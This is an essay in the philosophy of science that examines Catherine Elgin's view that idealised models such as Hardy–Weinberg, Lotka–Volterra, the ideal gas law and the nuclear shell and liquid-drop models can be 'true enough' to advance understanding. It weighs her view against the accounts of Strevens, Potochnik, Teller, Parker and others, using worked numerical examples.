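The sample is 80 heterozygotes short. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a million samples of this size, so at least one of the model's other assumptions must be false of these animals. We can't tell which one from the figures. The sample might come from two herds of 500 that never interbreed, one with p at 0.8 and the other with p at 0.4. Each herd would then fit the model exactly, with 320, 160 and 20 animals in the first and 80, 240 and 180 in the second, and together they would give the totals in the table. Or there might be a single herd in which heterozygotes survive only 71 per cent as often as the others, which would give the same proportions if p was about 0.59 at birth.

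In *True Enough*, Elgin says the model gives geneticists a "base rate" for judging how much a factor such as migration matters. The biologist with the 1,000 animals learns something from the model because it does not fit them.

### What "infinite population" removes

In a finite population the children's genes are a random sample of the parents' genes, and samples vary. Geneticists call the resulting changes genetic drift. If N individuals breed, the typical shift in p over one generation is

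√(pq / 2N)

Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.6 in a population of 50 breeding individuals. The standard deviation of its random change in one generation is about 0.049, so its frequency in the next generation might easily be 0.55 or 0.65 although nothing favours either allele. With 5,000 breeding individuals the standard deviation is about 0.005, and it approaches zero as the population grows.

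The shifts also add up over time until one allele disappears. On average, drift halves the share of heterozygotes in about 69 generations in a population of 50 breeding individuals, and in about 6,900 generations in a population of 5,000. The model's result that variation lasts for ever is therefore false of every real population, though large populations lose variation very slowly.

Elgin writes that sometimes "reality itself distorts", meaning that chance events in a real population can warp an underlying pattern. She treats drift as such a distortion, not as part of the pattern that the model leaves out for convenience. A biologist who wants to study the non-random factors does better with a model in which chance makes no difference.

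### Rice's objection

Rice agrees that the Hardy–Weinberg model helps biologists understand heredity, but he doesn't think Elgin can explain how. On her account, the model exemplifies how alleles are distributed when there are no evolutionary pressures. Real populations are always under such pressures, so Rice concludes that the model does not exemplify the salient features of any real population. He thinks the model is useful because it gives true information about how a population would behave if it were different.

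In her *Replies*, Elgin admits that she could have been clearer. She says that biologists who project the model's pattern onto a population are meant to learn only how one factor, the reshuffling of alleles in reproduction, contributes to the actual distribution of alleles. That distribution also depends on selection, migration, mutation and drift.

This answers Rice if the contribution is something that happens in the population, as it is with the sickle-cell gene. People who inherit two copies of the sickling allele have sickle-cell anaemia, whereas a single copy protects against malaria. Suppose the allele makes up 10 per cent of the gene pool in a malarial region, and people choose partners without regard to it. According to the model, of every 1,000 newborns 10 have two copies, 180 have one and 810 have none. Suppose that all 10 with two copies die young and that malaria kills 90 of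 those with none. Of the 900 survivors, 180 have one copy and 720 have none. The sickling allele is 180 of their 1,800 copies of the gene, still 10 per cent, so the next generation starts out the same. The model fits the newborns, apart from small effects of chance, but not the adults, for whom it would give 9, 162 and 729. The reshuffling it describes is a real stage in each generation.

Elgin's answer is weaker where causes don't act in separate stages. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice argues against the general assumption that we can separate what a system's relevant features contribute from what its irrelevant ones do. If animals prefer mates with their own genotype, the population has no stage of random reshuffling for the model to describe. The model still gives the figures that random mating would have produced, and in that case Rice's description of what biologists learn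 from it seems better than Elgin's.

### A drop leaving a tap

Elgin takes her second case, a dripping tap, from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who drew on work by Robert Batterman. Water hangs from the tap, its neck thins, and a drop breaks off. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of ordinary fluids, cover this process in principle, but the full calculation is extremely hard because the water's speed and the curvature of its surface change continuously.

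Close to the moment of breaking, physicists can simplify it. The neck is by then much longer than it is wide, so they treat the water as a vertical line and solve a problem in one dimension. They also ignore gravity, although gravity pulls the drop down in the first place. They can do this because surface tension acts more strongly on a thinner neck. A rough estimate of the acceleration it causes is

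σ / (ρr²)

where σ is the surface tension, ρ the density of the liquid and r the radius of the neck. For water and a radius of one millimetre this is about 70 metres per second squared, or seven times the acceleration due to gravity. For a hundredth of a millimetre it is about 700,000. Finally, the length and width of the part that matters both shrink towards zero, so the size of the whole body of fluid no longer affects its shape. The model thus explains why different liquids have the same shape at the point where they break. The likeness holds only very close to the break. Further away, a drop of glycerol trails a long thread, and a drop of water does not.

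Potochnik emphasises that people could not do the full calculation. Elgin replies that it would not be enough even if they could. It would track the shape of the nozzle and the pull of gravity at every instant, but nobody could tell from it that gravity is irrelevant near the break, that the solution also applies to other liquids, or why it stops applying.

An engineer might object that a good computer simulation can easily show this. She can run it with and without gravity and see that the last moments look the same. I think the objection helps Elgin more than it hurts her, because the run without gravity is itself an idealised model of a drop on Earth. But by comparing the runs, the engineer learns a plain truth about how little gravity matters.

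### Predators and prey

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently proposed a pair of equations for a population of V prey and P predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = bVP − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The prey multiply at rate r when there are no predators, and the predators die at rate m. VP stands for how often the two meet, a for how often a meeting kills the prey, and b for how much the meetings add to the number of predators. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply, then the prey decline, then the predators starve, and the prey recover.

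Over a whole cycle, the average number of prey is m/b and the average number of predators is r/a. If r = 0.5 and m = 0.2 per year, a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, the averages are 200 prey and 50 predators. If a poison then kills both at an extra rate of 0.1 per year, r falls to 0.4 and m rises to 0.3, so the averages become 300 prey and 40 predators. Ecologists call this effect, in which indiscriminate killing favours the prey, the Volterra Principle. Volterra used it to explain why predatory fish made up a larger share of the catch in the Adriatic when people fished less during the First World War.

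Elgin points out that the same equations apply to cheetahs and gazelles, to starfish and molluscs, and even to predatory lenders and needy borrowers. The equations contain nothing about how any of these pairs regulate their numbers, so a biologist who wants to know how one pair does this needs a more detailed model. But Elgin argues that separate, accurate accounts of each pair would hide the pattern they all share.

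Whether they follow it is an empirical question. Some researchers rely on long-term field studies, such as the one that has followed wolves and moose on Isle Royale in Lake Superior since 1959, and argue that accidental events control such populations more than their interaction does. If they are right about a pair of species, the equations show a pattern that the pair doesn't have, and leaving out the accidents is a mistake. Such cases don't refute Elgin's claim, which is only about effective models, but her claim gives biologists no way to tell in advance which details are noise.

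### Strevens on difference-makers

According to *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025), the philosopher Carl Hempel required the statements in an explanation to be true. Philosophers who think models can explain things have therefore tried to show that the models' falsehoods are harmless. Michael Strevens gives one of the most developed accounts of this kind in *Depth* (2011), a summary of his book of the same name.

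Strevens holds that to explain an event is to describe the causes that make a difference to whether it happens. One starts with the full causal story and removes details as long as the rest still guarantees the event or makes it very likely. If a brick breaks a window, the explanation has to include that the brick was heavy and fast enough, but it can leave out the exact weight. On Strevens's account, idealisations distort only the details that this procedure would remove. He thinks they are also useful, because a scientist who deliberately misdescribes a factor tells her readers that it is irrelevant.

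Strevens's example in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* is the sickling allele. Selection explains why the allele persists in malarial regions, and drift plays no role in the explanation, so a biologist can leave drift out of the model. Strevens believes an accurate model that included drift would also explain the allele's persistence.

Elgin agrees with much of this and uses the term "difference-maker" herself. But she thinks it shows only that idealised models are permissible, and she wants to show that they are better than accurate ones. Strevens's point about irrelevance already gives idealised models one advantage, so he and Elgin disagree less than she suggests. They still disagree about the accurate model. Strevens thinks it also explains, though it may communicate less clearly what matters, while Elgin thinks its extra detail can hinder understanding.

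Elgin and Strevens disagree more sharply about predators and prey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Strevens requires the systems that an explanation covers to have similar underlying physics, and lions hunting zebras differ physically from spiders catching flies. He therefore counts the Lotka–Volterra equations as a schema, which is incomplete until someone adds the mechanism. He accepts that scientists can take the mechanism for granted for a while, but thinks the explanation would be deeper if they spelled it out. Elgin objects that the pattern is informative because it doesn't depend on the mechanism. Potochnik adds that scientists seem content to use the equations as they are.

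I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. To explain why the hares in one valley are dying, we need to know how the lynx there hunt and breed. Describing each mechanism in turn doesn't explain why so many different predator-prey pairs fluctuate alike, and Elgin is right that the equations come closer. But Strevens is right that we still need to explain why such different animals all satisfy the equations.

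### Potochnik on a complex world and limited minds

In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik starts from the fact that every event has many interacting causes, of which people can track only a few. People understand and control things through simple patterns, so scientists resort to "lying a little bit". They simplify the parts of the world they are not currently interested in to get a better view of the parts they are. On her account, a person understands a phenomenon when she grasps a causal pattern that it really embodies and that bears on her question.

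Potochnik, unlike Strevens and (on her reading) Elgin, holds that scientists may misdescribe difference-makers too. Suppose selection alone would raise an allele's share from 50 to 70 per cent in twenty generations. In a population with 500 breeding individuals, drift would typically move the result by six or seven percentage points in either direction. If the actual share ends up at 64 per cent, drift has made a difference. Potochnik would still allow a biologist studying selection to treat the population as infinite, as long as drift has not swamped selection. A biologist studying drift cannot use the same assumption, because an infinite population has no drift.

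Strevens can reply that what counts as a difference-maker depends on what one is explaining. Drift makes no difference to the fact that the allele became much more common, but it does make a difference to the figure of 64 per cent. The two views disagree only about using the infinite model to explain the exact figure. Potochnik seems too permissive there, because the model explains most of the rise but not why it stopped six points short.

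Potochnik's view also explains why scientists keep several models of the same thing. In *Abandoning Veritism* she describes mountain bluebirds in North America, which settle in areas burned by wildfires until the more aggressive western bluebirds displace them. One biologist might ask how changing resources attract the western birds, another why some of them stay where they are, and a third what makes them aggressive. Each has reason to simplify something different. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) reports that Potochnik considers some idealisations permanent because scientists do not aim to remove them, and argues that the debate has relied on an unrealistically strong idea of what removing an idealisation would involve.

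### Would an omniscient being use models?

Elgin accepts that the world is complex and that minds are limited, but she thinks Potochnik's emphasis on the limits makes models sound like crutches. She argues that models are like microscopes, which let people see what no human eye could, rather than glasses, which correct defective sight. She concedes that Potochnik could also call microscopes a remedy for limited eyesight, so she offers calculus as a second analogy. Newton invented it to calculate things that nobody could calculate before, such as the speed of an accelerating body at an instant, and nobody regards it as a crutch that a finished science would throw away.

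Elgin argues that what people can find out depends on the data they can process as well as the data they collect. This is her answer to the possible objection that models, unlike instruments, don't collect data. She cites the philosopher Ian Hacking, who noted that once astronomers had a theory of pulsars, they found plenty of evidence of pulsars in old records.

Elgin makes her boldest statement in the abstract of a 2018 conference talk, *Models in Scientific Understanding*, where she writes that "even an omniscient God would do well to deploy idealized models" if God wanted to understand the patterns of fluid dynamics or population biology. Potochnik's account does not support this. In *The Diverse Aims of Science* she argues that understanding is partly a psychological state, so what produces it depends on who is trying to understand. She cites experiments suggesting that people look for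 broad patterns when they seek explanations, which sometimes leads them to overgeneralise, but these findings imply nothing about a very different kind of mind.

An omniscient being would already know that gravity is irrelevant near the break and that cheetahs and starfish follow the same equations, so she could not learn these things from a model. Elgin's claim is more plausible if it is about attention. Any mind, even an omniscient one, must disregard what distinguishes cheetahs from starfish to think about what they have in common. But disregarding differences is omission, and it does not require the omniscient being to represent anything falsely.

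### Whether the cases require falsehood

The same doubt applies to the three cases, even to the infinite population, which looks like the clearest falsehood among them. Strevens and Marshall Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, both point out that "infinite population" makes no sense if taken literally. In a population with infinitely many A's and infinitely many a's, neither has a definite share. Pairing them one to one makes A seem to be half the population, while taking two A's for every a makes it seem to be two thirds. Strevens treats the model as the limit that models of larger and larger finite populations approach. Abrams regards "infinite population" as a figure of speech for leaving out the effects of drift. He describes a textbook model by John Gillespie that has no drift although its population size is 5,000. The number is used only to determine when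 one allele has taken over and the simulation can stop.

If Abrams is right, biologists leave drift out and do not need to represent an infinite population. Potochnik would answer that they have to assume something about drift. She makes this point about game theory, where a model of how cooperation spreads has to assume something about inheritance and usually assumes, falsely, that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Likewise, a model that gives 0.6 as the next generation's value of p is wrong about nearly every real population. But biologists could use a true statement for much of the same purpose. In a population of 50 with no selection, mutation or migration, the expected value of p in the next generation is exactly 0.6.

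The Lotka–Volterra equations omit mechanisms and contain false assumptions. The term aVP implies that predators are insatiable, since each one kills a hundred times as many prey when prey are a hundred times as common. The term rV implies that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. The Volterra Principle doesn't depend on the second assumption. If food limits the prey in the earlier example to 1,000, the populations settle at 200 prey and 40 predators without the poison, and at 300 and 25 with it, so the poison still increases the prey and reduces the predators. Tim Räz, in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, describes how Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman derived the principle from several predator–prey models, and argues that these are versions of one general model. Whether there are several models or one, ecologists can correct a false assumption and still get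 the same pattern.

For the drop, the corresponding truth is that gravity matters less and less as the neck gets thinner. Physicists used false assumptions to reach this truth, but they can state it without them. Elgin sometimes overlooks her own distinction between being incomplete and being false. In her *Replies* she says that when the truth about something is noisy, a model that restricts itself to difference-makers "distances itself from truth", but a model that only leaves out the noise is incomplete.

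The exaggerated drawing of the Earth's orbit is better evidence that distortion can help understanding, since it shows the ellipse only because its proportions are wrong. People need this distortion because their eyes are too weak to tell the real orbit from a circle. An omniscient being would have no use for the drawing, so the distortion is needed because of human limits, which is the reason Potochnik gives.

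## How closely a model must fit its target

Scientists have to decide how much falsehood to accept in a model, whether its falsehoods help people understand or merely do no harm. Elgin answers that a model must be true enough for the purpose. She then has to explain what kind of measure "enough" is and what determines it.

### Truth as a threshold

Epistemologists traditionally define knowledge as true belief that meets a further condition, such as being justified or being produced by a reliable process. In *True Enough*, Elgin points out that they require most of these conditions to be met only to a sufficient degree. A doctor can know that a child has measles without ruling out every other illness that causes a rash. A clock that is occasionally wrong can still be a source of knowledge. People can believe that a train leaves at nine while being less sure of it than of their own names. Truth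 is the one requirement that epistemologists treat as absolute. Elgin asks why, and proposes a threshold for truth as well, so that a claim is acceptable if it is "close enough to the truth".

Justification and reliability come in degrees, but truth in Elgin's sense does not, so she cannot mean that a claim is "true enough" when it has a certain amount of truth. Some false claims are, however, further from the facts than others. "The Earth is a sphere" and "the Earth is flat" are both false, but the first is much closer. The Earth bulges at the equator, making its diameter there only about a third of one per cent larger than from pole to pole, which is one millimetre on a globe 30 centimetres across.

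A veritist can also object that people accept imperfect justification because they want it as a means to true belief. An archer needs only a steady enough hand, but it doesn't follow that the arrow needs only to land near the target. This objection seems right as far as it goes. The parallel with justification shows that a threshold for truth would not be strange, but Elgin needs the scientific cases to show that epistemologists should adopt one.

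De Regt notes that whether a claim is true enough depends on what it is supposed to be true enough for, so nobody can judge this by looking at the claim in isolation.

### What sets the threshold

In the 2022 paper, Elgin says that a model's adequacy depends on how well it serves its epistemic end, which is to answer a particular question or to improve people's understanding of some range of phenomena. She gives no formula for how closely a model must fit its target.

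The question a model is meant to answer determines which features of its target matter. An economist who wants to know why car sales rise and fall can model buyers as perfectly rational if their individual quirks cancel out. A psychologist looking at the same purchases to learn why teenage boys like flashy cars cannot ignore that distortion, because the quirks are what she is studying.

People who care about the same feature can still need different degrees of precision. Suppose a class seals carbon dioxide in a flask at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The ideal gas law puts the pressure about half a per cent too high, which hardly matters if the pupils only want to see that the pressure rises when the gas is warmed. If they use the flask as a thermometer and calculate the temperature from the law, their answer will be off by about 1.5 degrees. GPS needs much greater precision. Because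 of relativity, the clocks on its satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, less than one part in two billion. If engineers ignored the difference, receivers' position errors would grow by roughly ten kilometres a day.

How closely a model must fit also depends on the range of cases it has to cover. An engineer designing one kind of tank needs an equation that is accurate enough at one pressure, while someone compiling a reference table needs one that is accurate enough at every pressure in the table.

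Finally, the threshold depends on what people already accept. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler built a model of the orbit of Mars that disagreed with the planet's observed position by as much as eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He remarked that Ptolemy, whose observations were good only to about ten minutes, could have ignored such a gap. But Kepler was using Tycho Brahe's observations, which he trusted to within about two minutes. He therefore had reason to believe that the error was not in the observations, so he gave up the model and eventually arrived at the ellipse.

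### Two ways to be true enough

In her *Replies*, Elgin says that falsehoods are felicitous when they diverge from the truth only to a negligible degree or only in negligible respects. The spherical model of the Earth is an example of the first, since its shape is slightly wrong everywhere.

The assumption that gas molecules have no size, by contrast, is not nearly true, because any real molecule is infinitely larger than a point. Elgin similarly does not count infinite populations as approximations, because a very large finite number is as far from infinity as a small one. The assumption about molecules is acceptable when their size has almost no effect on the pressure, as in carbon dioxide at ordinary pressure and room temperature, where the molecules make less than 0.2 per cent of the volume unavailable to one another.

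The phrase "close enough to the truth" describes only part of Elgin's view. Potochnik separates an idealised representation, such as the ideal gas law, from the idealisations behind it, such as the assumption that molecules are points that don't interact. She holds that the representation should be approximately true but the idealisations need not be. This suggests a simple rule that an assumption may be as false as one likes if the results are close to the truth.

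The rule works for gases but is too narrow for some other models. The biologist with the 1,000 animals learned something from the Hardy–Weinberg model although its figures were not close to hers. The model had to be right about what random mating alone would produce, so that she could attribute the shortfall of heterozygotes to something else.

### Carbon dioxide in a tank

The gas laws show how one model can pass and fail with the same substance at the same temperature. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected the ideal gas law for two of the things it leaves out:

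(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b measures how much room the molecules of one mole take up, so V − nb is the space left for them to move in. The constant a measures how strongly they attract one another. Molecules about to hit the wall are held back by the ones behind them, which lowers the pressure. This effect grows with the square of the density, because a denser gas has more molecules hitting the wall and more molecules pulling them back. (Elgin's 2022 paper misprints the equation as k = n²a/V², which is only the correction for attraction.)

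For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar litres squared per mole squared and b is about 0.0427 litres per mole, where one bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere. At 300 kelvin (27 degrees Celsius), the pressures in bar are as follows.

| Volume per mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.014 | 1.010 | 1.009 |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 | 40.0 | 38.7 |

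At 24.6 litres per mole, the ideal gas law overestimates the measured pressure by 0.5 per cent and the van der Waals equation by less than 0.1 per cent, so their results differ by about 0.4 per cent. At 0.5 litres per mole, where the gas is about fifty times as dense, the ideal gas law overestimates the pressure by 29 per cent and the van der Waals equation by about 3 per cent. At this density, the ideal gas law's result is 25 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation's.

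At 0.5 litres, allowing for the size of the molecules raises the calculated pressure from 49.9 to 54.5 bar, and allowing for the attraction between them then lowers it by 14.6 bar. At 24.6 litres, the same corrections are about 0.002 and 0.006 bar.

Whether an error of 29 per cent counts as a failure depends on the question the model is used to answer. Suppose a worker puts 88 grams (two moles) of carbon dioxide into a one-litre cylinder that can safely hold 60 bar. She calculates a pressure of 49.9 bar from the ideal gas law and correctly concludes that the cylinder will hold. A customer later reads the actual pressure, 38.7 bar, on the gauge and uses the same law to work out how much gas he bought. He gets 68 grams and wrongly complains that the seller has cheated him.

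The ideal gas law also misses a pattern at this density. Under the law, pressure is proportional to temperature, so warming the cylinder from 300 to 330 kelvin would raise the pressure by 10 per cent. The van der Waals equation gives a rise of about 14 per cent.

### Why the most accurate equation is not always the best

The van der Waals equation is not the end of the series. For one mole of gas, the virial equation is

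PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The coefficients B, C and D depend on the gas and its temperature. B reflects the forces between pairs of molecules, C those within groups of three, and so on. As long as the gas is not too dense, physicists can make the result more accurate by adding terms. For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the measured value of B is about −0.122 litres per mole and that of C is about 0.0049 litres squared per mole squared. At 0.5 litres, the first correction lowers the calculated pressure from 49.9 to 37.7 bar, and the second raises it to 38.7. This agrees with the table, as expected, because physicists obtain B and C by fitting the equation to measurements.

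Elgin asks why the virial equation hasn't replaced the simpler laws, since physicists could use it everywhere and attend only to the terms they need. In the flask at ordinary pressure, the C term changes the result by less than one pascal, about as much as air pressure drops over a seven-centimetre rise in height. She thinks keeping even so small a term can mislead.

Her reason comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people convey more than they literally say. One of his maxims for conversation is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Listeners assume that speakers follow such rules, so if a doctor tells a patient to take a tablet with water from a blue glass, the patient will think the colour matters. Similarly, Elgin argues that someone who presents the virial equation with five terms suggests that all five are relevant to the problem.

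Nawar makes two objections. First, Grice's maxim concerns what people communicate, whereas a person's understanding depends on what she has grasped, whether or not she talks about it. Second, speakers can cancel a misleading suggestion. The doctor can add that any glass will do, and a physicist can say that everything after the second term is negligible here. Similarly, Nawar says, a textbook can restrict Snell's law to isotropic media and add that it is a good rule of thumb for many other media.

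Elgin replies that the maxim is useful in conversation because people grasp the relations between relevant factors better when irrelevant ones are left out, even when they are thinking alone. She concludes that Grice's rule is a conversational maxim because it is "an epistemic maxim".

This answers the first objection but not the second. Elgin says that including many factors and then explaining that they don't matter invites confusion, which is plausible for a beginner who faces an endless series. But a physicist who knows that C contributes less than one pascal in the flask and about one bar in the cylinder understands why the ideal gas law works in the flask and fails in the cylinder. She couldn't learn this from PV = nRT alone. Elgin says the full calculation of a drop leaving a tap would not reveal that gravity is irrelevant near the break, but with the virial equation, anyone who puts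 in the numbers for a gas can see which terms are small.

The case therefore supports keeping both equations, which is all that is required for Elgin's conclusion that scientists have reason to keep using simpler models when more detailed ones are available. Potochnik likewise writes that the ideal gas law is enough for some projects and that others call for the van der Waals equation.

### Two models of the nucleus

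The gas laws form a series in which each equation improves on the last, so one could still see the simpler ones as convenient substitutes for the best. Nuclear physicists, however, use two models, neither of which improves on the other.

In the liquid-drop model, the protons and neutrons of a nucleus behave like molecules in a drop of water. Each attracts only its near neighbours, and those at the surface have fewer neighbours, so a nucleus has something like surface tension. The protons also repel one another electrically. Physicists use the model to explain why heavy nuclei release energy when they split. If a uranium nucleus with 236 particles divides into two equal halves, the total surface area grows, which takes about 177 million electronvolts (MeV), but the energy from electrical repulsion falls by about 360 MeV. The difference, about 180 MeV, is close to the measured value of roughly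 200 MeV for uranium fission.

The drop model has no good explanation for why nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually stable. Physicists call these numbers magic. Tin, with 50 protons, has ten stable isotopes, more than any other element. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen independently explained the magic numbers with the shell model, in which each proton or neutron moves almost freely in its own orbit under the average pull of all the others. The orbits come in groups of similar energy, called shells, and a nucleus is especially stable when a shell is full.

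Lead-208, for example, has 126 neutrons, which fill a shell, and removing one takes about 7.4 MeV. Removing a neutron from lead-209, which has one more, takes only 3.9 MeV, because the extra neutron sits alone in the next shell. The standard liquid-drop formula, with a common choice of constants, gives about 6.9 and 5.2 MeV. It predicts some decrease because it includes a term for the pairing of neutrons, but only about half of the real one.

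Elgin loosely describes the second model, the shell model, as one of a "rigid shell". Its shells are groups of energy levels, and nothing in the model resembles a hard casing. The two models conflict over how the particles move. Molecules in a liquid constantly collide with their neighbours, whereas particles in the shell model hardly collide at all. Elgin's main point still holds. A physicist studying fission needs a different model from one studying magic numbers, and neither model is simply a more accurate version of the other. She says the question for a user is which model, if either, suits her present purpose.

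The two models are less isolated from each other than Elgin's account suggests, however. Physicists keep their inferences from each one apart, but since the 1960s they have also calculated the energies of nuclei by taking a smooth value from the drop model and adding a correction from the shell model, a method due to Vilen Strutinsky. They can also explain why particles packed so closely can move almost freely. Two neutrons, or two protons, cannot occupy the same state, and most collisions would knock particles into states that are already full, so those collisions cannot happen. Although the two pictures cannot be combined literally, knowing why both work is part of understanding the nucleus.

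### When the target has no exact value

In all these examples, the model could be compared with a measured value. Paul Teller argues that such exact values are themselves idealisations. People usually take a measurement to be accurate if it is close enough to the true value for present purposes. In *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, Teller objects that a phrase such as "the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House" doesn't pick out one true value, because it leaves open whether the vestibule counts, whether the doors are shut and whether there is an audience. He doesn't deny that nature contains exact quantities, only that people's words pick out any one of them.

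Experts on measurement try to remove the vagueness by specifying the conditions. An international guide gives the example of the speed of sound in dry air with a stated mixture of gases, at 273.15 kelvin and 101,325 pascals. Teller reads the temperature as 273.15 give or take 0.005, which leaves a range of about six millimetres per second in the speed. If the temperature is instead taken as perfectly exact, no real air satisfies the description.

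In practice, when the target has no single exact value, the model's purpose determines how close a figure must be. Suppose the temperature in a hall varies by two degrees, so that the speed of sound ranges from 343 to about 344.2 metres per second. An acoustician wants to know how long sound takes to reach a seat 30 metres away. Any speed in that range gives about 87 milliseconds, and the results differ by at most 0.3 milliseconds, too little for a listener to notice as a delay. A figure of 343.2071 would be no more useful to her than 343, and the extra digits would not be more accurate, because the hall has no single speed of sound.

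Teller rejects the reply that the true speed lies somewhere within a range, because it reintroduces the exact value he has just questioned. The veritist avoids this problem by saying that the speed is within the range everywhere in the hall. But this still requires a speed at each point, and Teller regards speed itself as an idealised quantity, a limit of averages that breaks down at small enough scales. His argument is strongest against perfect accuracy, which the acoustician does not need.

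In *Modeling Truth*, a draft from 2016, Teller argues that ordinary statements can be true even when they are imprecise. He compares two maps of towns A, B and C, where B and C are equally far from A. One map has sharp lines and inaccurately shows the distances as slightly different. The other is too blurred to show whether the distances differ, so a reader can't point to any error in it. Teller proposes that an imprecise statement is true if the only way to bring it closer to the facts is to make it more precise. On this view, "sound travels at 343 metres per second in this hall" can be literally true, whereas Elgin would call it false but true enough.

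Teller's test is a good alternative for figures that are slightly off, but it doesn't cover every felicitous falsehood. "Gas molecules have no size" can be corrected to "gas molecules have some size", which is no more precise. The original statement is therefore plainly false by Teller's test, and its usefulness needs another explanation.

### Other standards of fit

De Regt finds that the phrase "close enough to the truth" recalls Karl Popper's earlier idea of verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, and complains that Elgin leaves readers to guess whether she would accept Popper's analysis of it. In that analysis, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has all the other's true logical consequences, has no false ones that the other lacks, and does better on at least one of these counts.

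Popper's definition does not work for false theories, as the carbon dioxide in the cylinder shows. The van der Waals figure of 40.0 bar implies that the pressure is below 45 bar, which is true and doesn't follow from the ideal gas figure of 49.9 bar. Both figures imply that the pressure is above 39.5 bar, which is false. The van der Waals figure therefore also implies that the pressure is between 39.5 and 45 bar, which is false and doesn't follow from the ideal gas figure. Because the better equation has a false consequence that the worse one lacks, it is not closer to the truth by Popper's definition. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the same problem arises for any two false theories.

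Popper thought science should aim at theories ever closer to the truth. Elgin could not adopt this idea even with a better definition of closeness to the truth, because she thinks the ideal gas law is sometimes preferable to an equation that is closer to the truth in every relevant case.

Ronald Giere's standard is closer to Elgin's. He holds that a model is similar to its target in certain respects and to certain degrees, and that scientists have to say which. In one of his examples, the Earth and the Moon are modeled as two particles that attract each other by Newton's law of gravity. The respects are their positions and velocities, the degree is "very close", and the model implies nothing about oceans. Elgin uses almost the same terms when she mentions negligible respects and degrees. But Giere's standard is based on similarity, so it fits the biologist with the 1,000 animals less well,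 because her population does not resemble her model in the respect she is studying.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, goes further than Giere by asking whether a model is adequate for a purpose and defining adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a particular instance if that use of it achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if such uses are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example of a type of use involves a computer model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following a set procedure under normal working conditions, to predict correctly whether the water will exceed dangerous levels within 48 hours.

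On Parker's view, a model has to suit its user, the method and the circumstances, as well as the target and the goal. For example, calculating the volume of a gas from its pressure takes one division with the ideal gas law, but the van der Waals equation requires solving a cubic, so a student with a pencil and two minutes may find only the cruder law adequate. Elgin would probably count the difficulty of solving the cubic as a practical limitation. She evaluates models by their contribution to understanding, whereas Parker's purposes include predicting, teaching and protecting people from floods.

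Parker's view also makes evaluation more cautious. If the storm-surge model is good at predicting dangerous water levels, that alone is no reason to trust it for another purpose, such as predicting where the water will flow after it breaches a sea wall. Evaluators need separate evidence for each purpose.

This is difficult when the people who make something do not know what others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that when one group generates data and another uses them, adequacy for purpose may not be a good way to evaluate the data, and illustrates this with research on microbes. Compilers of gas tables have the same problem. They can't check their figures against every purpose, so they sensibly publish the most accurate ones they can, with an estimate of the error.

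Elgin's earlier standard was the broadest. In *Reconceptions in Philosophy*, she and Goodman proposed replacing truth with rightness, which applies to samples, pictures and classifications as well as statements. They treated rightness as a matter of fitting and working. A swatch of cloth, for example, is a right sample if it is a fair one, which depends partly on how tailors and customers use swatches. So a symbol has to fit established practice and whatever else people accept, as well as the thing it stands for. Elgin kept this idea in *True Enough*, where a model must fit into a wider body of commitments. Rightness explains well why Kepler, who trusted Brahe's observations, could not accept an error that Ptolemy could. But it doesn't determine how large an error is too large, and people need a specific question to decide that.

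### Choosing a purpose to suit the model

If a model's purpose determines how well it must fit, someone could defend any model by picking a purpose for which it works. The belief that the Earth is flat serves a builder well. Over ten metres, the Earth's surface drops away from a level line by less than a hundredth of a millimetre, but over a ten-kilometre canal it drops by about eight metres.

The builder's success is no evidence that the whole Earth is flat, though. It shows only that flatness is a good assumption over short distances, which every surveyor already accepts. A believer in a flat Earth who retreats to that claim no longer disagrees with anyone. People can narrow a model's purpose until it fits well enough, but doing so also narrows what they can claim for the model.

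A harder case is a model that gives the right answer by luck. At 300 kelvin and about 600 bar, carbon dioxide is a liquid denser than water, but the ideal gas law still gives nearly the right pressure. The attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure and their size raises it, and under these conditions the two effects happen to roughly cancel. At 400 bar the ideal gas law is already about 40 per cent too high. The van der Waals equation, which is more accurate for the cylinder, cannot be used at 600 bar because the volume it subtracts for the molecules is larger than the total volume.

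At 600 bar, one calculation with PV = nRT holds up even though the forces between molecules are enormous. This is a problem for Elgin's claim that if such calculations hold up in a real system, we have reason to think that these forces play no significant role there. The inference is safe only if the law keeps working when the conditions change.

By Parker's definitions, the ideal gas law is adequate for that one calculation but not for a type of use that includes other pressures. Parker thinks a model is unlikely to be adequate for a type of use by luck, as long as the type covers more than a few possible instances. But somebody could define the type as "calculating the pressure of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin when it is within a few bar of 600". That type covers any number of possible instances, and the law would be adequate in all of them.

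Elgin's account does better here because it requires more than correct answers. A felicitous falsehood has to give access to some feature of its target, and not by accident. The ideal gas law exemplifies how pressure depends on volume and temperature, but carbon dioxide near 600 bar doesn't follow that pattern. Halving the volume of an ideal gas doubles its pressure, but halving the liquid's volume would take far more than 1,200 bar. So the law can give the correct number without helping anyone understand the liquid.

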